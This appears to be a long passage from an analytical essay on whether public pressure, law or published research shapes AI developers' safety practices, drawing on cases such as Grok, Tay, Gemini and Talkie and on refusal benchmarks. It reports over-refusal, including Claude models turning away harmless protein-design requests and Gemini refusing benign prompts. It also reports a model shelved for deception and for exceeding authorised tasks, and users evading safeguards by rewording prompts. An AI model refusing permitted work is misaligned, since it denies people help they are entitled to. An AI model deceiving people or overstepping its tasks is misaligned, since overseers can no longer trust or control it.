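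The comparison has a serious weakness because the version on X was both more visible and more heavily regulated, so the effects of public anger and law can't be separated. It also can't separate Ofcom's influence from that of California, whose inquiry CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* describes alongside those of other regulators, or from that of the countries that had blocked Grok altogether. AI Forensics published no matching percentages for the website and app, so researchers can't subtract one version's change from the other's, as they would in a controlled study. The two versions may also have had different customers. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode, and some people who paid for private use presumably wanted explicit images, so tighter limits on the website and app could have cost xAI more sales.

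Comparing the iPhone app with the website would give better evidence of Apple's influence, because Apple can remove the app but has no power over the website. AI Forensics reported on the two together, so its findings can't be used for this comparison.

Later changes give a clearer view of the law's influence. By October xAI had stopped anyone with a British internet address from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the Grok app, as Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reported. British law requires services that publish pornography to check their users' ages, and Ofcom had said in February that it was considering whether to investigate xAI over this. A safeguard that stops at a national border almost certainly has a local cause. (A British user can get round the restriction with a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from.)

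Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also describes a smaller fault that sometimes let accounts without a verified age see pornography on X that should have been hidden. The company changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok, so Ofcom may have obtained this fix without any public outcry over that particular problem. But X was already under formal investigation, and an age check controls who sees material without changing what a model will produce.

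### What still got through

The January changes didn't solve the problem. In its April report on Apple's letter, NBC News found that users could still get round some of the restrictions by rewording their prompts. Reuters testers got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

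In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 20 October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, nevertheless gave X as an example of a company that had changed its behaviour. He and the journalists could both be right. The flood of images on X did subside, as anyone could confirm by looking at Grok's public posts. Finding out whether a reworded prompt still works takes more persistence, and a company under pressure may reasonably start by fixing the failure everyone can see.

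The main regulators had still not reached final decisions by early December. Ofcom had narrowed its investigation but not closed it, and the European Commission's was also still open. Most of xAI's changes in January therefore came from the threat of penalties, which can be enough to make a company act when it doesn't know how large they will be. The EU's new ban on systems that make such images came eleven months after the craze.

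### Tay, before the modern methods existed

xAI made all of its changes after safety methods had become public. In a much older scandal, a company acted without most of those methods.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised. The company had already built filters and tested Tay under a range of conditions, which were early forms of two familiar practices, but it hadn't prepared for a coordinated attack like this.

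Microsoft's next English-language chatbot after Tay, Zo, came out in December 2016 and avoided politics and religion. It often changed the subject when a user mentioned a sensitive topic, even in a harmless remark. Zo was released before the June 2017 paper that showed how to train AI systems on human preferences at scale, and several years before developers used that method to train chatbots to refuse.

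Of the cases here, Tay best supports the strong form of the pressure explanation. After Tay humiliated Microsoft, the company made its next chatbot, Zo, decline certain topics without waiting for the modern techniques. Word filters were old technology by then, though, and Microsoft could have borrowed the idea from any moderated web forum. Pressure was enough to produce the practice, but Zo's safeguard was clumsy, and the better technique came later.

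### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Some official orders change a product without affecting what the model says. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, hadn't informed the people concerned, and didn't check users' ages. A fault at OpenAI earlier that month had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

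The Garante then listed its demands, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. By then it had published clearer information about its use of personal data, added a form for Europeans to object to their data being used in training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. Users could also ask OpenAI to delete false information about them.

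These are well-known data protection measures, and OpenAI didn't need an AI safety paper for any of them. The cause is clearer than in the Grok case, because one authority made specific demands and OpenAI met enough of them to return. But the Garante had asked for privacy notices and age checks, so those are what OpenAI added. ChatGPT's refusal to give bomb recipes can't be a result of the order, because it already refused when it launched.

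### Gemini and the price of embarrassment

Public anger can also make a developer undo a safeguard. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew people of various ethnic backgrounds even when this was historically wrong, as with German soldiers of the Second World War. Google had adjusted the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It also admitted that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

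Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people on 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature. It brought them back for paying users at the end of August, with a new image model and a ban on realistic pictures of identifiable individuals. Switching off a feature, retraining and testing again were established methods. The criticism had begun with a measure intended to prevent embarrassment, so a developer can't protect its brand simply by adding restrictions.

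Journalists often use share prices to show the cost of such an episode. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4 percent on 26 February, the Monday after the pause, cutting its market value by more than $70 billion. If offended users did cause a loss of that size, almost any safeguard would be worth its cost.

A one-day fall in a company's share price is weak evidence, however. A sound study estimates how the shares would have moved anyway, given the rest of the market, and then checks whether the remaining change is larger than ordinary daily noise. If that noise is about 1.75 percent, which is plausible for a large technology company, an average loss of 1 percent per scandal would be distinguishable from chance only after about a dozen comparable incidents. Investors may also have cared less about the images than about whether Google was falling behind in AI, and Alphabet's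 shares had recovered within about a month. xAI had no publicly traded shares in January 2026, so the Grok scandal adds no share-price data.

Brand damage may still be a powerful incentive. Managers can fear a scandal even if it does no lasting harm to the share price, and their fear determines what they build.

### Talkie's removal

Apple treated the companion app Talkie much more harshly than it treated Grok. Talkie belongs to the Chinese developer MiniMax and lets people chat with invented characters, often romantically. Its app and website had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). In November, ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Talkie's characters had sent sexual and abusive messages to children.

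Apple removed the AI chatbot app Talkie from its App Store worldwide after reporters asked the company for comment (Prokerala, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026). Apple cited sexual content as the reason (AppleInsider, *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation*, 2026). The reporters' questions probably prompted the decision, since Apple acted after receiving them and parents had already complained about such apps. That Tuesday, Talkie was still on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times.

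Talkie already had an 18+ rating, but it let users state their own age. The failure was therefore partly a lack of age checks, which stricter ratings alone would not have fixed. Removing the app from the App Store doesn't fix it either, because this keeps new iPhone users away while the characters can behave as before on Google Play and on the web. Neither MiniMax nor Apple responded immediately to requests for comment, and the reports describe no new safeguard in the model.

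MiniMax may have been slow to act because a safeguard that made its characters less engaging would have threatened its main business. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, brought in more than 60 percent of the company's income in 2024, and users reportedly spend over 70 minutes a day on them. By 2026 MiniMax had shifted towards business customers, so a stricter app may now do less harm to its business than before, while the scandal may do more.

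In July China banned intimate relationships between minors and AI companions and ordered companies to reduce emotional dependency. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off humanlike characters and custom agents in their apps, which required no advanced technique. Users who had grown attached to their companions reacted with a backlash. The two companies' products became more alike because each company dropped the feature that was hard to make safe. Someone counting safeguards could easily miss this kind of convergence because there is no filter or refusal to count.

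### The trouble with choosing scandals

These cases are a biased sample because they were all included because something went visibly wrong and somebody responded. Suppose developers' products have 1,000 serious faults, 20 of which become scandals, and developers fix 18 of those 20. Anyone who studied only the scandals would conclude that pressure works 90 percent of the time, whether developers had fixed most of the other 980 faults or almost none.

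A better sample would start with the faults. Researchers could report the same jailbreak privately to ten developers, wait a few months to see who fixed it, then publish it and see who acted next. The fixes made before publication would show what developers do without a scandal, though some developers might fix the fault only because they expect the researchers to publish. Supplying a working defence in only some cases would help separate the effect of pressure from that of a published method. The historical cases can't separate the two, because a large safety literature was already available for almost everything that has happened since ChatGPT's release.

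The harms in these cases were also unusually easy to notice. Tay and Grok posted in public, Gemini's users shared its pictures, and parents could read Talkie's messages on their children's phones. A chatbot that helps someone make a toxin does so in a private conversation, and the user has no reason to complain. Grok had posted millions of images where anyone could see them, but Cheshire told the committee that Ofcom still didn't know what the chatbot had done until it investigated.

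## Comparisons between developers under different pressure

Comparing developers avoids the bias of studying only scandals, because it includes companies that stayed out of the news. Developers can all read the same published papers, but they have different customers and governments, and the public sees some of their products much more than others. If pressure matters, their safeguards should vary with these differences.

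### Twelve frameworks compared

METR divided the twelve safety frameworks into nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and recorded which companies include each one.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for release | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 | Naver |
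| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out the model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies include all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates. Some of the elements that every company includes, such as a procedure for updating the policy, place almost no burden on a company. A condition for halting development, however, could force a company to give up its next product.

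The frameworks also cover different risks. Most concentrate on biological weapons, hacking and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. A bank or insurer might well raise these risks with a supplier, so Cohere's framework looks much like what customer pressure alone would produce.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more made the same promise later. Naver and Magic published within a few months. Seven others did not publish until early 2025, several of them a few days before the Paris summit.

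By then, Anthropic's framework had been public for 17 months, and anyone could have copied it. The deadline probably made these seven companies act, since the framework's publication evidently hadn't been enough. But nobody could fine a company for missing the deadline, and eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework in December 2025.

The Seoul text also helps explain why the frameworks have similar contents, separately from any safety paper or customer demand. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to halt development if they couldn't keep risk below them. Yet a third of the frameworks have no conditions for halting development.

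### What companies documented for the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence from its public documents. The average score was 53.3 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent.

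All 16 companies had published what their models can do, which they would want customers to know anyway. Much less of the testing was thorough: only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming across every risk area in the commitments. Programmes that pay outsiders to report weaknesses averaged 34.4 percent. Protection of model parameters averaged only about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.)

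Information sharing averaged 53 percent across its four indicators, but the rates varied widely. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, nine shared information with other companies, seven belonged to a forum that passes on information about risks, and only two shared non-public information with the government. Joining a forum requires little of a company, but giving officials access to an unreleased model exposes the company to awkward findings.

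These scores measure documentation up to the end of 2024. A company may guard its parameters well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. The two scorers also disagreed at first on almost a quarter of the 480 scores, mainly because the commitments were vague.

Labels that show where an image or recording came from are one shared technique. The eight companies whose models produce images or audio averaged 83.9 percent on this commitment, and many use the same industry standard, Content Credentials. Six of the eight help run the organization behind that standard. Companies that write a technical standard together will use similar methods whether or not customers ask for them, and without having to learn them from a rival's paper.

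Members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. These members have a lot to lose from a scandal, but the forum also publishes technical reports that help them meet their commitments, so they had more guidance as well as more pressure.

### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader and more recent evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed with 1.32, then the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last at 0.33.

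Converting the grades to numbers gives a rough ranking of the six areas. Information sharing averages 1.6, current harms 1.3, and safety frameworks 1.2. Risk assessment and governance both average about 1.0, and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, averages 0.4. Customers notice harmful output and regulators increasingly require frameworks, but hardly any customers ask suppliers how they would control such AI. The ranking therefore fits the explanation that commercial and regulatory pressure drives these practices, although the experts may simply have graded existential safety by a harder standard.

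The law in a company's home country doesn't predict its grade well. Mistral got a low grade even though it is based in the EU, which has the most demanding rules for general-purpose models, and xAI did far worse than Anthropic under the same American laws. Mistral's grade is weaker evidence against the pressure explanation than it seems, because the Commission couldn't enforce the EU's rules until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral may also have a framework that the experts couldn't see, since the Code of Practice requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office but not always to publish them.

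The index contains a clearer example of the law's effect. It credits all three Chinese companies with labelling AI-generated text, because a national standard from 2025 requires them to. Of the other six, only Google DeepMind marks text, with a hidden statistical pattern. OpenAI has developed a method but hasn't deployed it, partly because people could tamper with the mark. American companies clearly know how to do this, so a lack of published methods can't explain the difference. (The institute seems to have relied on the legal duty itself, and may not have checked how well each Chinese product complies.)

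No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the experts examined. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic had used them on the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the method was already known. But the trials are slow and expensive, and no law specifically requires them. The pressure explanation gives a better reason why companies would neglect this method, although neither explanation predicts that they will adopt every useful method they know about.

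### How often models refuse

Documents and grades are indirect evidence of how a model behaves. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024) tested 22 models on 5,694 risky prompts based on the 314 risk categories of AIR 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89 percent of the prompts, while DBRX Instruct, from the business software company Databricks, refused 15 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's index includes results from the same benchmark in May 2026. Seven of the eight models scored between 77 and 94 percent, and Mistral's scored 40 percent. Comparing these scores with the 2024 results overstates how much developers converged in two years, because the 2024 test included older and smaller models, while the 2026 figures cover one leading model per developer.

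The developers differ much more on biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 15 prompts that openly sought to make something biologically harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The table compares the results with the general benchmark and with a set of hazardous virology questions from the safety index. Lower virology scores count as safer in the index, so the last column subtracts them from 100 to give the apparent refusal rate.

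| Developer | General risky requests | Openly harmful biology | Hazardous virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86% | 100% | 58% |
| OpenAI | 93% | 100% | 16% |
| Google | 77% | 96% | Under 1% |
| xAI | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| Z.ai | 94% | 73% | 2% |
| Alibaba | 86% | 48% | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 1% or 15%, depending on the model | 0% |
| Mistral | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Some developers' scores come from different models in different columns, so small gaps mean little, but large ones are harder to dismiss. Z.ai has the highest score on general requests but refuses very few virology questions. DeepSeek does about as well as Google and xAI on general requests but refuses almost none of the openly harmful biology requests. Outsiders can rarely judge an answer about a virus, so developers feel less pressure to handle these questions well. The virology questions also have legitimate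 uses, so developers have a reason to answer some of them.

The gaps can be almost as wide within one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused every openly harmful biology prompt, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 10.7 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent, and the smaller Flash Lite refused 45.3 percent. Both companies evidently knew how to train a model to refuse these prompts. They may have kept their strongest safeguards for their most capable models, as safety frameworks generally recommend, or the smaller models may have been worse at recognising danger.

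Weidener and colleagues also tested models on 141 protein-design prompts that varied the target from harmless human proteins to dangerous toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The researchers detected no difference between American and Asian developers on the harmless prompts, but they tested too few models to rule out a moderate one.

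Customers would hardly have asked for some of these refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33 percent of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent, even though both already refused all of the most dangerous ones. The stricter model turned away more biologists without catching more of the dangerous requests in the test. Anthropic may have feared a disaster, or a regulator, more than it feared losing these customers. (The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves, so they had reason to care about over-refusal.)

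Models respond more alike when the harm is obvious. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models declined about 95 percent of requests about violent crimes and 91 percent of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 47 percent of requests for specialised advice. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues had similarly found that models refused hate speech most often, and that advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law was among the categories they refused least. Commercial pressure should produce this pattern, since people pay for advice and complain when they don't get it. But most requests for advice are also much less dangerous than a request to help with a murder, so models from a developer that cared only about safety would show some of the same pattern.

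### China and the United States

Chinese and American developers read the same research, much of it in English, but work under different laws. China's standard sets a minimum refusal rate for political questions, and no American law does. If pressure determines what models refuse, Chinese models should refuse more political questions than American models do, but not necessarily more questions about weapons.

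In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the questions and the Western models refused 0 to 3 percent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in technology or caution can't fully explain it.

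A broader test gave a much less certain result. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging elections and persecuting minorities, and on harmful requests that weren't political. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large, and the difference vanished without GPT-4o and Gemini. Western models also refuse to help rig elections, so such prompts are poorly suited to showing what Chinese law adds.

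Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they set the same lawful, peaceful political requests in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when a request concerned Beijing than when the same request concerned Washington. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the people would be supporting the government. General caution wouldn't explain these differences, and a developer wouldn't learn to train a model this way from the literature on preventing harm.

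Chinese law is the obvious explanation for pro-Beijing answers from Chinese models, but training data could also contribute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to satisfy Chinese censors, yet Osmonbekov reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, 2026). CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Stricter training of the model's Chinese answers could cause that difference, but so could a lot of Chinese news in the training data.

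Russia provides a second case. In tests reported in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer when asked in Russian about political figures. Some models in the tests, however, refused only because they didn't recognise the politician.

American models did better at refusing hacking and other malicious requests. When NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, tested models with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure maximum ability, so the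 results can't be used to compare refusals. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of a later version.

Chinese developers thus have strong safeguards where their government demands them and often weaker ones elsewhere, although they could read about both kinds. This is some of the best evidence for the pressure explanation. The pattern has exceptions, such as Kimi K2.6, which refused all of the openly harmful biology prompts. NIST is also part of a government competing with China, so independent tests are desirable, but that is little reason to think NIST invented a gap this large.

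### One model, hosted and downloaded

Comparing two versions of the same model controls for most differences in staff and knowledge. DeepSeek runs its R1 model in an official app, where Chinese rules apply directly, and also lets people download the parameters and run the model anywhere.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's app also has server-side filters that monitor the conversation and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Alibaba seems to do something similar. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive prompts sent to the hosted Qwen3 Max returned error codes, which suggests that a filter stopped the prompts before they reached the model.

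Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the downloaded version of R1 still censors its answers, even though it lacks the app's filters. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered this censorship, after removing any that three American models classified as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 percent of cases and openly refused in the rest, so a benchmark that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

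The filters on the app are consistent with legal pressure, but they are weak evidence on their own because DeepSeek couldn't make people who download the model run them. The censorship in the model's parameters is more informative because it affects users in countries where no law requires it. DeepSeek may have trained one model for the strictest market because training two would have cost more. The effects of one government's pressure can therefore reach other countries through downloads, though users who dislike the result can alter the model, as several groups have done with R1.

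Naseh and colleagues also found evidence of how much the developers share. Before building their own collection, they tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them, because many were requests for something harmful regardless of the country. They call refusals that models share "global censorship" and those specific to one model "local censorship". Differences in law explain local censorship well but are much less useful for explaining global censorship, which is most of what needs explaining. None of these studies compared the hosted and downloaded R1 on weapons, where the result would bear more directly on shared safety practices.

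### When safeguards become expensive

A developer that adopted a safeguard because of outside pressure is likely to weaken it if keeping it becomes too costly. The most expensive promise in a safety framework is to stop building or releasing a model, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers to them.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic replaced a firm commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they would support a joint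 pause by several companies in several countries, though neither offered to go first.

This is the race that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. The companies knew as much about safety as before, so a change in published knowledge can't explain the retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. But over the same period, five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. Legal pressure seems to have produced more detailed documents while competition weakened the costliest promise in them, and both changes made the companies more alike.

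In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it, which is evidence that internal standards can stop a release even without a scandal. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since a business that lets an AI agent into its accounts doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its instructions. The EU had also gained the power to restrict models a few weeks earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and delaying one faulty product for a month or two is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended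 pause that companies no longer promise to make alone.

### Why exposure is hard to isolate

The main weakness of these comparisons is that the companies most exposed to pressure also tend to be the largest, employ the most safety researchers and read the most papers. A correlation between exposure and safety therefore doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

Suppose the correlation between a company's exposure to pressure and the size of its safety staff is 0.9 (an invented but plausible figure). Estimating the separate effect of exposure would then take 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times as many companies as if the two were unrelated. The safety index would need about 47 companies instead of nine. There aren't 47 developers of leading models, and many of those that do exist copy from each other.

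The companies that break the pattern are more informative, and they are slight evidence against brand risk as the explanation. Apple has one of the most valuable brands in the world and came last on the White House commitments, although it signed a year after most of the others and says little about its work. Amazon sells to a very large number of businesses, yet its Nova Pro refused only 9.3 percent of the openly harmful biology prompts. Anthropic has far fewer consumers than OpenAI or Google and got the highest grade in the safety index. Its research staff and its founders' concern about AI risk probably explain that grade better than fear of bad press does, but those factors would not explain why xAI, which has few safety staff, refused the biology prompts as reliably as Anthropic did.

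## Where the techniques came from, and what insiders say

Anthropic's and xAI's models refuse openly harmful biology requests equally often, but this doesn't show whether the two companies learned their methods from the same papers. Technical reports can help, because developers often say in them which earlier methods they used. But a citation only shows that the engineers knew about a paper, and they might have achieved the same result without it.

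### How RLHF spread

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of RLHF in June 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot to do one.

The method took years to reach a chatbot. In 2017, Paul Christiano, the paper's lead author, helped try it on an early kind of language model, but the results were not promising. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. In January 2022 it announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

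Other developers followed:

| Date | Developer and model | Link to the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Anthropic's research assistant | Several founders came from OpenAI |
| September 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow | DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper |
| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | Cited papers by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen | Cited the 2017 paper and InstructGPT |
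| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | Used a simpler variant that Stanford researchers had published |

The first three laboratories were closely connected. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger team for training language models this way, moved to DeepMind. Because of Galton's problem, the three laboratories are closer to one independent case than to three. Meta and Alibaba fit the publication explanation better, since their reports cite the papers they worked from.

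But Meta and Alibaba could have read the 2017 paper years earlier. It had been public for six years when Meta released Llama 2, while ChatGPT had been a hit for less than eight months. Part of the delay was probably technical, because there was little point in refining the behavior of a language model that could barely hold a conversation. Still, a rival's commercial success seems to have prompted the companies to adopt the paper's technique when the paper alone had not.

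In the Llama 2 paper, Meta's researchers were unusually frank about why they chose reinforcement learning. Many had at first preferred to have people write example answers for the system to imitate, but they changed their minds because reinforcement learning worked very well and saved time and money.

Developers had a commercial motive to adopt RLHF, because customers wanted a chatbot that did what they asked and RLHF produced one. That motive has little to do with scandal or law. The same technique can train a model to comply with dangerous requests if the raters reward compliance, so the spread of RLHF doesn't by itself explain why different developers train their models to refuse them. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning extensively, yet its models refused few of the openly harmful biology prompts in RefusalBench.

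Developers have since extended reinforcement learning well beyond human ratings. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training a model in sandboxes on hundreds of kinds of task at once, with checks on the quality of the exercises. This training mainly makes a model more capable, and few customers would consider it a safety method.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022. The model first drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI system compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness.

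Google's first Gemini report, a year later, credited Constitutional AI and described using versions of Google's own content policy as the principles. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model also cited Constitutional AI. But DeepSeek used AI feedback to improve answers to open-ended questions that a computer couldn't simply mark right or wrong, so its use of a safety technique doesn't necessarily mean it adopted the safety practice.

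The origin of OpenAI's version is harder to trace. The company disclosed in March 2023 that it had used classifiers built from GPT-4 to compare answers with written rules and reward the model for refusing the right requests. OpenAI had finished the first stage of GPT-4's training in August 2022 and spent the following months on safety, so this work may have been under way before Anthropic's paper appeared. DeepMind's Sparrow had also used a list of rules, with people judging whether the chatbot broke them. OpenAI's researchers may have had the idea independently, borrowed it from Sparrow, or heard about it from friends at other companies.

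### Filters and red teams

Content filters began as tools for moderating websites. Google's Perspective, released in 2017, scored readers' comments for toxicity. In 2020 Facebook researchers described a chatbot that ran a classifier on both the user's message and its own reply, and changed the subject if either was offensive. OpenAI published the method behind its moderation tool in August 2022.

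Later filters show clearer signs of influence. When Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, it compared the filter with OpenAI's tool, and Google compared ShieldGemma with Llama Guard the following year. A developer that wants to beat a rival's filter on the same test has a reason to make its own filter recognise similar categories of harm. Published benchmarks can therefore make filters more alike even if each company builds its own.

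Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, target universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic trains the classifiers on ordinary harmless conversations as well as synthetic examples. OpenAI's two-stage filter for Astra has much the same purpose but a different design.

A company that has a filter may not apply it to everything. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders who compared only the company's published methods would have missed this.

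Red-teaming is older still. Armies and computer-security teams had long staged attacks on their own side, and AI researchers added new methods. DeepMind used one language model to write attacks on another in February 2022, and Anthropic released almost 39,000 attacks written by people that August.

Developers can now buy much of this work. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company gave four outside organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI covered hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Apollo has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A testing firm takes its methods from one client to the next, so its clients can end up with similar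 tests even if they haven't read each other's papers.

### Would someone else have developed RLHF?

In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against people who thought it had sped up dangerous AI. Much of the debate about its harm depended on what companies would have done without this research. The pressure and publication explanations also differ on that question.

Christiano was sceptical that nobody else would have done it. He thought the team behind ChatGPT, which he believed John Schulman had led, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. A critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so his team was a poor example of independent invention. The critic also argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the 18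 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.)

The gap was actually about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which makes the lack of imitators more striking. But DeepMind had built Sparrow by then, and *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists it beside ChatGPT and Claude as a prominent application of the method. The critic's claim was therefore somewhat too strong, although Sparrow was hardly an independent invention, since DeepMind had helped write the original paper. The early RLHF chatbots came from one small circle of researchers, and there is no clear example of an outsider developing the method independently.

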